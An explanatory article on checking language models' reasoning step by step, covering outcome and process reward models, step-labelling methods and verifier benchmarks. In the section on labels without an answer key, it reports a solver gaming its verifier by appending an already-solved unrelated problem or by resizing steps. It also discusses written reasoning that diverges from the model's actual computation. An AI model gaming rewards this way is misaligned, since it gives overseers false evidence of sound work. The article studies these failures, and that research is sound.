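# Checking the reasoning steps of language models with planned tool use and external evidence

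## What does it mean to check a model's reasoning step by step?

A large language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Given a mathematics problem, a question about a document or a task on a computer, it can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. Step-by-step checking means judging each part of it separately. Checking only the final answer takes less work and is often sufficient, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning is sound.

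The *solver* is the model that writes the solution, and the *verifier* is the model or program that judges whether the reasoning is correct. One language model can do both. A *step* is the unit that the verifier judges, usually a line or a paragraph, or a single action when the model works as an agent (a system that acts in an environment such as a browser or code editor). Steps have no natural size. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical step as one coherent unit, such as a deduction or an intermediate conclusion, but also lists methods in which a step is a single token or the whole response. In practice, many researchers split the text at line breaks.

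A solution to a problem *q* consists of steps *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₜ. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives the whole solution one score. Its developers train it on solutions marked right or wrong by their final answers. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores or labels each step, given the problem and the previous steps. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs earn numerical scores and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

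An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a solver's answer is correct on problems that have no answer key. When there is a key, a simple program can compare the answer with it.

### A right answer from two errors

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which a solver answers "What is 15% of 80?" in two steps.

| Line of the solution | Outcome check | Step check |
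|---|---|---|
| To find 15% of 80, multiply 80 by 0.2 | No verdict | Incorrect: 15% is 0.15 |
| 80 × 0.2 = 12 | No verdict | Incorrect: 80 × 0.2 is 16 |
| Answer: 12 | Correct | Correct number, but it does not follow from the lines above |

Advani mentions only the wrong factor, but the multiplication is wrong too. The wrong factor should have raised the result from 12 to 16, but the multiplication error lowers it by 4, back to 12. An outcome check passes the solution because its final answer matches the correct answer, 12. A step check rejects both lines. If the task is first-error identification, which means finding the earliest wrong step or reporting that there is none, the answer is line one.

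The difference matters when someone reuses the method. A solver that takes 15% to be 0.2 will get 40 instead of 30 for 15% of 200, unless another error happens to cancel the first. It also matters in training. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *TIM-PRM* that training on outcomes alone often fails to penalise solutions that reach the right answer by luck, and so reinforces their faulty logic.

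It is hard to say how common such cases are. Advani collected 10,734 solutions from three small, now old models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and reports flawed reasoning in 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. Three other language models graded each step 0, 0.5 or 1, and a solution counted as flawed if its average score fell below 0.8. This threshold is strict for short solutions, since a two-step solution fails if even one step scores 0.5. The figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is, and they provide little evidence about larger models.

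### Written steps and actual computation

The written steps in the percentage example lead to 16, so they cannot explain where the 12 came from. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses similar documented cases, in which models made errors in intermediate steps but still gave correct answers, and interprets them as a sign of computation that the written steps left out. One possibility is that the models recalled the answers from memory. In an experiment in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), models had to answer without writing any reasoning. For problems where the written solution had jumped to a correct answer that its steps did not support, the correct answer was among the models' top candidates 83% of the time.

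A verifier can check only the steps a model writes, which may not be the computation that produced the answer.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict its final answer partway through the reasoning. On multiple-choice questions that mostly needed recall, the probes could predict the answer long before a second model could do so from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' lead was much smaller. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer within a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps don't change the answer's probability.

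A step's wording also isn't a reliable sign of whether the step mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sampled many continuations from before and after each step to measure how much the step changed the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. In one geometry solution, two self-checking sentences looked almost alike, but the first left that chance unchanged and the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues also trained judge models to find the influential steps. The judges did this reasonably well in solutions that ended wrong, but poorly in solutions that ended right.

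The written steps are the right thing to check for a reader who needs a sound proof, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what happened in the model's activations. They are weaker evidence for a reader who wants to know why the model reached a decision, even when every step is correct.

### Kinds of verifier and uses of their verdicts

Verifiers differ in what they do before they reach a verdict. The simplest kind returns a number for each step without an explanation. A *generative verifier* writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. Both are usually *passive verifiers*, which judge only from the text and image they are given. Kuang and colleagues argue that passive verifiers tend to accept a false premise because the solution states it, such as a claim that a graph is a parabola. A *tool-using verifier* can call an outside program or another model and read the reply before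 it judges. Kuang and colleagues' verifier first writes down what needs checking, then asks a separate tool an open question about the image ("What is the shape of the graph?") and compares the reply with the step.

The verdicts have four main uses. The first is choosing among answers, as in best-of-N, where the solver produces N solutions and the one the verifier scores highest is selected. The second is guiding a search, where verdicts on unfinished solutions determine which ones the solver continues. The third is training, where the verdict serves as the reward. A PRM is imperfect, however, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a solver can learn to exploit its flaws and get higher scores without reasoning any better. The fourth is auditing, where the verifier flags doubtful reasoning for a person to review.

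These uses require different things from a verifier. Best-of-N only requires a good ranking, so a verifier that is too harsh on all solutions equally can still pick the best one. An auditor often has only one solution to judge, so the verdict itself has to be right.

### From outcome labels to step labels, 2021–2023

The early work all concerned verifiers that output a score, starting with verifiers trained on whether final answers were correct. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps each. They sampled 100 solutions to every training problem, marked each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier to predict the mark. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions per problem, and the top-ranked solution was used as the answer. This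 improved performance about as much as making the solver 30 times larger.

Cobbe and colleagues made two observations that anticipated later work. Some solutions reached the right answer by flawed reasoning but were still labeled correct in the training data. Also, with the smaller of their two main models, results improved as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then declined. They suggest that a wider search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

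Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) then tested whether feedback on steps works better than feedback on answers, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They also used GSM8K, with a model of 70 billion parameters, and measured two error rates separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right answers whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step according to human annotators. An outcome check misses these cases.

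They compared a solver trained only on whether its final answers were right with one trained to imitate human-written solutions. For the PRM, annotators looked for the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model solutions. Steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels. In each test the solver wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected among them.

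| What the solver learned from | Selection by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two ways of training the solver give nearly the same final-answer results but differ more in trace error, so an evaluation based only on final answers would have missed most of the difference. The trace error figures are noisy, though. The 4.4% is an average over annotators, and it becomes 0.6% if an error counts only when both annotators saw it and 8.3% if one was enough, so the PRM's small lead over the ORM means little.

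In one of the bad cases that Uesato and colleagues print, a man changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day, and the solver must work out how many masks he uses in two days. Its answer, 12, is right, and so are both of its multiplications, but it also states that "there are 2 days in a day". Different errors need different checks, since checking the arithmetic with a calculator would catch the error in the solution about 15% of 80 but not this one.

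Unexpectedly, the ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. They caution that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

OpenAI repeated the comparison with far more labels and on MATH, a much harder dataset than GSM8K. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of solutions written by a model that the team had fine-tuned from GPT-4. A step was positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for example valid but a poor idea. The labellers knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference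 solution, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current best PRM had scored highly, because the PRM must have scored at least one step in each of these incorrectly. In a smaller simulation, they estimated that this kind of selection made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

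In Lightman and colleagues' main test, the solver generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The PRM's top-ranked solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from exams too recent to have been in the training data, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

The main comparison was not quite fair, because the two verifiers were trained on different sets of solutions and the ORM's set was about ten times larger. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models. The large PRM supplied the labels instead of humans, and every verifier in a comparison was trained on the same solutions. Verifiers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. The researchers attributed the earlier near-tie at DeepMind to the small number of step labels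 used there, because in their own results, too, a little step feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback.

However, Lightman and colleagues graded everything by final answers. They showed that step labels make a verifier better at finding right answers, but not that the chosen solutions were sound throughout, which is what trace error measures. PRM800K can also contain few examples like the percentage problem, because only about 14% of its solutions reach the correct answer.

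*MM-PRM* (2025) describes human step labelling as slow, costly and hard to extend, especially when the labellers must be experts. Many later projects replaced human labels with automatic ones, which rate a step by how often new attempts that continue from it reach the right answer.

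## What makes a step correct, and who decides?

A step is *valid* if it follows from the problem and the steps before it, and *promising* if the solver is likely to reach the right answer from there. Many datasets label both kinds of step "correct", so verifiers trained on them learn a mixture of the two.

Steps are often valid but not promising, or the reverse. Restating the problem is valid, but it brings the solver no closer to an answer. Multiplying 80 by 0.2 to find 15% of 80 is invalid, but a solver that corrects the error on the next line can still answer 12. Unlike validity, promise also depends on who continues the solution, because a strong solver can reach the answer from steps where a weak one fails.

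*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs, which judge whether the current step is correct, from *value models*, which predict whether the solution will reach a correct answer. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that a PRM's labels mark whether a step is correct, which need not mean that the model is on the right path.

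### The neutral label and steps after an error

The human labels in OpenAI's PRM800K dataset mix validity and promise through the neutral label. The paper describes neutral steps as ambiguous, but its appendix on labelling instructions defines them more exactly. A neutral step is correct and reasonable in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step must also make progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

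Under these instructions, a step must make progress to count as positive rather than neutral. A correct step counts as negative if its computation is hard to verify. Lightman and colleagues had a practical reason to care about progress, because early in the project some solutions got stuck in endless neutral steps that were reasonable but led nowhere. When they later used the PRM to rank solutions, they got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive, which brings the score closer to measuring validity alone.

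Datasets also differ on steps that build correctly on an earlier error. Suppose a solver mistakenly writes "multiply 80 by 0.2" and then correctly calculates "80 × 0.2 = 16". Uesato and colleagues would have counted the second step as incorrect, like everything after the first major mistake. Lightman and colleagues' labellers would usually have stopped before reaching it. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba delete such steps from the training data, on the grounds that their validity no longer matters.

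Some newer datasets would label the line correct. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels a step by whether it is valid given the steps before it, even in a chain that contains errors. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, judge the logic of each step independently. All these conventions identify the same first error, but the choice between them matters to someone who wants to repair a solution and needs to know which later lines are worth keeping.

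### Labels from people

Step labels commonly come from human annotators, rollouts or an automated judge, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 human labels on 101,599 solutions and used roughly 800,000 of them for training. They discarded the rest because the labels served only for quality control or the labeller couldn't complete the task.

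Applicants for the main phase of labelling first had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. In each of the ten later rounds, the team mixed in 10 to 20 more test problems and removed labellers whose quality dropped too far. Labellers saved work by stopping at the first error. Without an answer key, a person judging a whole solution has to look for its first mistake anyway, so marking where it occurs takes little extra effort.

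Even careful annotators disagree, as they did in DeepMind's experiment. Kamoi and colleagues report that ProcessBench, a test set in which experts marked the first error in each solution, excludes 30% of the annotated solutions because agreement was too low. The remaining solutions are probably the clearer cases.

### Labels from rollouts

A rollout is one sampled completion of a solution. To label step *t*, a program gives a solver the problem and the first *t* steps, samples *K* completions and compares their final answers with the answer key:

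*c*ₜ = (number of rollouts from step *t* that reach the right answer) / *K*

The result is a Monte Carlo label. If two of three rollouts succeed, the score is 2/3. A *soft label* is the score itself. A *hard label* is either "correct" or "incorrect", and a step is usually labeled correct if at least one rollout succeeds.

The formula measures how promising a step is. Suppose *K* is 8 and a weak solver tries two problems. One asks for the last two digits of 7 raised to the power 7⁷, which are 43, and the other asks for 15% of 80.

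| First step | Valid? | Successful rollouts | Soft label | Hard label, one success needed | Hard label, more than half needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7⁴ = 2,401, so multiplying by 7⁴ leaves the last two digits unchanged | Yes | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | Correct | Incorrect |
| To find 15% of 80, multiply 80 by 0.2 | No | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Correct | Correct |

The valid step scores low because the solver rarely finishes the hard problem, while the wrong step scores high because the solver usually corrects the mistake. Both hard-label rules accept the wrong step, and the stricter rule also rejects the valid one.

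Chance can also make a label wrong. If the solver's true success rate from the valid step is one in eight, all eight rollouts will fail about 34% of the time, and even the lenient rule will then label the step incorrect. More rollouts reduce this risk but take more compute. They also make the lenient rule more likely to accept the wrong step, because at least one rollout is more likely to recover.

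Math-Shepherd, a method by Wang and colleagues, popularized this kind of labelling. It runs rollouts from every step and uses hard labels. With eight rollouts per step, a 20-step solution needs 160 rollouts.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of rollouts needed with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by binary search. If an eight-step solution first goes wrong at step 7, the algorithm starts by running rollouts from step 4. Some succeed, so it searches the second half. Some rollouts from step 6 also succeed, but none from step 7 do. The algorithm has then located the error in three rounds of rollouts, whereas testing every step would take eight.

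The search relies on the solver never recovering from an error. If step 3 were wrong but one rollout from step 4 still reached the right answer, the algorithm would accept the first four steps and look for the error among the later steps.

OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and reuses them. It first searches wrong solutions that branch off from a point where most rollouts succeed, because a solver should have avoided those mistakes. With the same amount of compute, it produced 15 million labels, while the step-by-step method produced 200,000. Luo and colleagues trained their PRM on 1.5 million of OmegaPRM's labels.

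They report that Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from sampling 64 solutions and taking a majority vote, which reached 67.2% without any PRM. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added the other 2.2 points. With a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, accuracy in the same test was 67.6%.

### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

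A language model can also label steps by reading them, a method called *LLM-as-a-judge*. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba compared the sources of labels by training a 7-billion-parameter verifier on each. They tested the verifiers on ProcessBench, whose F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, and on choosing the best of eight solutions.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy of chosen answers |
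|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, same solutions as the row above | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because only their labels differ. The verifier trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and used the least data, although those labels covered only the MATH dataset. The order is almost reversed in the last column, where a plain majority vote scored 66.2%, better than all four verifiers. That column measures only final answers, so a verifier that predicts success can do well on it without finding errors.

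The team then combined rollouts with the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, in *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution only if both methods locate the error in the same place. This left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. The verifier trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. In this test, adding rollouts to the judge reduced the amount of training data needed but did not improve accuracy.

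For their released models, Zhang and colleagues started with three million samples and filtered out half. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a model trained on human labels. The first model also had several times as much training data, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

Soft and hard labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better after it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because soft labels give many entirely correct steps a score below 1, which blurs the line between right and wrong. Their results also got worse as they required more successful rollouts before accepting a step. In contrast, Luo and colleagues found that soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy in classifying steps on a small test set of theirs, against 63.3% for hard labels. The better choice seems to depend on how the rest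 of the data is prepared.

### Labels from a calculator or a proof checker

A tool can test a step without rollouts or a judge's opinion. *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Wolfram Alpha, a program that solves equations and checks calculations. A language model proposes three possible next steps at each point in a solution, and a tree search explores the more promising branches. The system turns each intermediate step into a Wolfram Alpha query and records +1 if the step passes and −1 if it fails.

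The final label depends on the sum of the step's own result, the average result of the later steps in a rollout, and the final answer's result multiplied by a weight β. If the sum is positive, the step counts as correct. The label therefore still mixes whether a step is valid with whether it leads to a right answer. For example, if β is 1 and all steps have equal weight, a step that fails its check gets −1, but passing later steps and a right answer each add 1, so the total is +1 and the failed step is labeled correct. The team discards samples whose written explanation conflicts with the label, which may remove some of these cases.

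GroundedPRM, trained on about 40,000 samples, scored 39.7 on ProcessBench. The best of the other automatically labelled verifiers in the team's comparison scored 31.5 with more than ten times the data. The team left out Alibaba's filtered model, which scored 73.5 after training on far more data than either.

A second test compared GroundedPRM with training on human labels, using the same number of samples for each. With 10,000 samples, GroundedPRM scored 35.0 and training on human labels scored 25.9. With 40,000, the largest size tested, the scores were 39.7 and 39.0. The advantage of the tool-based labels was thus greatest when data was scarce.

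The team also removed parts of the system to see what mattered:

| Version of GroundedPRM | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 39.7 |
| Tool checks only, without final answers | 35.0 |
| Final answers only, without tool checks | 1.7 |
| Full training, but no written explanation before the verdict | 28.8 |

The score of 1.7 is not typical of verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels, since others score around 30. The drop to 28.8 suggests that a good part of GroundedPRM's performance comes from writing out an analysis, not just from the labels.

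Kamoi and colleagues avoided mixing validity with promise by starting from formal tasks, whose steps are already in a notation that a program can check. Their paper first appeared as *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools*. They used Z3, which determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, and Isabelle, which checks formal proofs.

One example has three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. A solver correctly derives B, then infers C from B and "A implies B". C is true, but the solver should have cited "B implies C". Z3 finds that the cited statements can hold while C is false, so the step gets the label "incorrect". A rollout from this step would probably still end in the right answer.

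The dataset contains 40,000 steps, half from logic problems and half from formal proofs about school mathematics. Half of the steps are wrong. Labelling them takes no language model calls beyond the one that writes the solution, whereas Monte Carlo labelling takes about eight more calls for each step.

### From formal tasks to ordinary prose

Kamoi and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on these formal steps and tested them on solutions in ordinary language. On ProcessBench they measured AUROC, the percent chance that a verifier scores a random correct step above a random wrong one. Guessing would score 50. Llama's score rose from 67.4 to 77.3 and Qwen's from 75.9 to 85.8. These scores are not comparable with the F1 scores above.

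The gains were smaller when the verifiers had to choose the best of seven solutions:

| Type of problem | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in prose | 53.0% → 54.7% | 64.8% → 66.2% |
| Logic in prose | 48.9% → 50.6% | 54.2% → 56.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8% → 55.6% | 58.4% → 58.4% |
| Time slots, tracking objects, sorting words | 74.0% → 80.0% | 69.7% → 70.7% |
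| Academic questions without mathematics | 56.8% → 54.8% | 58.0% → 60.4% |

The mathematics gains are small but statistically significant for both models. On tasks unlike the training data, Llama improves clearly in two of the three rows and Qwen improves slightly. A newer model, Qwen 3 4B, improved only from 86.5% to 87.2% on average over five benchmarks. Formal labels therefore also help with reasoning written in prose, but they seem to help less in choosing answers when the model is already good at the task.

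Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, tried to explain the transfer with a mathematical guarantee. Simplified, their bound is:

error on new tasks ≤ error on training data + tool error + *D*(1 + 2*L*) + terms for model complexity and sample size

*D* is the distance between the formal steps and the new steps, from 0 (same distribution) to 1 (no overlap), and *L* measures how sharply the verifier's score can change. Formal notation and English prose barely overlap as text, so *D* is close to 1 and the bound allows any error up to 1, the maximum possible. The bound becomes informative only if some representation makes the two kinds of step look alike, and whether a model learns such a representation still needs explaining.

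### Labels without an answer key

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) labelled steps without needing a known final answer, as rollouts do, or formal steps, as formal tools do. They generated eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems and had a 32-billion-parameter model check every solution 16 times. A majority vote decided the label of each step. From the 16 written checks of each solution, they picked one that agreed with the vote on every step to use for training.

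The team labelled 788 steps by hand, without seeing the automatic labels. A single check matched the hand labels on 76% of the steps, and the vote of 16 checks matched them on 89%. If each check had erred independently on 24% of the steps, the vote would have matched about 99% of the time. The checks must often make the same mistake, or some of the hand labels are debatable.

A 14-billion-parameter verifier scored 63.9 on ProcessBench when trained on single checks and 67.5 when trained on the voted labels. Training on labels from a model that had seen the correct final answers gave 66.4. Rahman and colleagues think seeing the answers biased this model toward accepting flawed steps when a solution's final answer was right and rejecting sound ones when it was wrong. The method also works without a large checking model. When a 14-billion-parameter model did the checking, voting raised the score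 from 61.8 to 65.1.

They also used the verifier's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. The solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, started at 34.5% average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Training raised this to 43.9% with rewards from an answer key and to 47.4% with rewards from the verifier. The verifier's lead is less certain than it looks, because two of the benchmarks are 30-question competitions, and on each of these the solver trained with the verifier got one more problem right.

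In this run, the verifier explained and judged each step, then gave a single yes or no for the whole solution, which served as the reward. With a verifier that judged the steps without explaining them, the solver reached only 44.1%, although that verifier had scored higher on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7).

The solver found three ways to exploit the rewards in other runs:

- It appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the verifier judged that one. Test accuracy fell to nearly zero while the reward stayed high.
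- When the reward depended on the share of correct steps, it split simple operations into many tiny steps.
- When the reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, it put the whole solution into one step.

Strict formatting rules prevented the first exploit. Using a vote on final answers directly as the reward failed differently, because after about 150 training steps the solver had learned to produce identical wrong answers.

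### Which errors reach the verifier?

A verifier trained on rollouts is limited by the solver that produced them. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison at Alibaba, a verifier trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled samples scored 74.0 on school problems, against 68.2 for one trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, it scored 19.8 against the human-labelled verifier's 44.3. It accepted only 54.4% of the sound solutions there, while the verifier trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4%. This would happen if valid steps on hard problems often got failing labels.

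Verifiers trained on labels from rollouts also learn to overlook errors that don't make the final answer wrong. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the correct answer despite a flawed step. A verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the flawed step in 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels and 53.9% for the filtered 7-billion-parameter model.

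When a judge misses an error, anything that relies on its verdict inherits the mistake. The verifier that accepted 95.4% of sound Omni-MATH solutions located the error in only 22.3% of flawed ones. The project page for *GroundedPRM* gives an example in which GPT-4o accepts a step with a simple addition error. The step adds nine quiz scores and gets 570, which is the total without the last score of 60, instead of 630. Voting over repeated checks can correct an occasional mistake like this, but not one that the judge makes nearly every time.

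Labels made with tools contain different errors. Wolfram Alpha caught the wrong sum, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that such tools often miss deeper logical flaws, so a step with correct arithmetic in a bad argument can be labelled correct. Training on labels from formal tools can also make a verifier too strict. In one of Kamoi and colleagues' examples, a solution rounds 5.444… to 5.44 in a step where the exact value doesn't matter. The untrained model scored this step 1.00, and the model trained on formal labels scored it 0.68.

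## How is a verifier's own judgement tested?

To test a verifier, researchers collect written solutions, have people or strong models mark the steps, and compare the verifier's marks with theirs. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows an example problem that asks for a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 such that cos *n*° equals cos 568°. The solver correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), although the two have opposite signs. Human experts marked this step, the third, as the first error. A verifier gets credit for the item only if it names the same step.

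### How the scores work

Suppose a benchmark has five solutions with four steps each. Verifier A answers "correct" every time without reading anything. Verifier B reads the steps but makes some mistakes.

| Solution | Wrong steps | Steps A flags | Steps B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None |
| 2 | None | None | None |
| 3 | None | None | Step 4 |
| 4 | Step 2 | None | Step 2 |
| 5 | Steps 3 and 4 | None | Step 4 |

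Four common measures give very different pictures of the two verifiers:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy over steps | 85% | 90% |
| Step-level macro F1 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| Plain accuracy in first-error identification | 60% | 60% |
| ProcessBench F1 | 0 | 57.1 |

Plain accuracy flatters A because 17 of the 20 steps are correct.

*Macro F1* is the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wrong steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags. B flags three steps, including two of the three wrong ones, so its precision and recall are both 2/3 and its F1 is 66.7. For correct steps, B's precision and recall are both 16/17, so its F1 is 94.1 and its macro F1 is 80.4. A has an F1 of 91.9 for correct steps but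 0 for wrong ones.

In first-error identification, B gets no credit for solution 5 because it names step 4 instead of step 3. A does as well as B on plain accuracy because three of the five solutions have no errors.

*ProcessBench F1* prevents this by combining two accuracies:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the accuracy on flawed solutions and *b* the accuracy on flawless ones. A has *a* = 0 and *b* = 100%, so its score is 0. B has *a* = 50% and *b* = 66.7%, so its score is 57.1. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the same formula *balanced F1*. It also reports *balanced accuracy*, the simple average of *a* and *b*, which would be 50% for A.

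Real verifiers can behave like A. On Pandit and colleagues' benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B had a balanced accuracy of 49.4% in first-error identification but a balanced F1 of 2.5. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the flawless solutions and located the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones.

### Benchmarks of written mathematics

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems, 400 for school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each for problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The models divided their solutions into steps inconsistently, so Zheng and colleagues used another model to redraw the step boundaries. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution. Three experts judged each one, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three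 agreed. The team dropped any solution on which no three experts agreed.

The team chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among those with right answers, the experts found a flawed step in 3.5% of solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. These figures are more trustworthy than Advani's because people marked the steps, though the solvers date from 2024. Checking only the answer therefore probably misses more errors as problems get harder.

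In December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average F1, at 87.9. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 71.5, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The best process reward model (PRM), which was trained on PRM800K, scored 56.5.

*PRMBench* (2025) tests verifiers on specific kinds of error. A language model inserted mistakes into correct solutions from PRM800K, and people checked the results. The 6,216 cases contain about 83,000 steps and fall into three groups. Simplicity covers redundant and circular steps, soundness covers false or inconsistent ones, and sensitivity covers missing conditions and misleading statements. The main score, PRMScore, is the average of an F1 for erroneous reasoning and an F1 for correct reasoning, as *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains.

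Among the early general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Thinking had the highest PRMScore, 70.3. In November 2026, *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reported 74.6 for a trained verifier with 14 billion parameters, but did not compare it with any general-purpose model from 2026. The last stage of the verifier's training also used examples from PRM800K, the dataset PRMBench comes from. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* leaves such verifiers out of its PRMBench results because of this overlap. The overlap probably explains little of the verifier's score, since a smaller version scored 72.9 before that stage and 73.9 after it.

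Inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own, and most ProcessBench problems have a short answer that a verifier might already know. Pandit and colleagues designed Hard2Verify to avoid both weaknesses. They took 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Of the 200 solutions they kept, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof.

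Mathematicians, most with graduate training, spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. Their rule was strict: a step is wrong if it contains a mistake, builds on an earlier mistake or relies on a result without properly justifying it. By this standard 58% of the steps were correct, but Claude Sonnet 4 produced only four flawless solutions out of 72.

The verifiers had to label every step and, in a separate test, name the first error. A solution as a whole counted as correct only if all its steps did. These were the balanced F1 scores in October 2025:

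| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

The last verifier, a process reward model from Alibaba, had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. Whole-solution scores are the highest because a verifier can correctly judge a solution to be flawed even when it flags the wrong step.

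The prompt also changed the results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled every step and the researchers took the first error from its labels, its first-error score rose from 52.5 to 62.8. The same change lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. A benchmark score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so small differences between scores from different papers mean little.

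### Problems with images

*VisualPRM* (2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, which draws its questions and images from five existing benchmarks, including MMMU and MathVision. It contains 2,866 solutions with 26,950 step labels, or about nine steps per solution, according to *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

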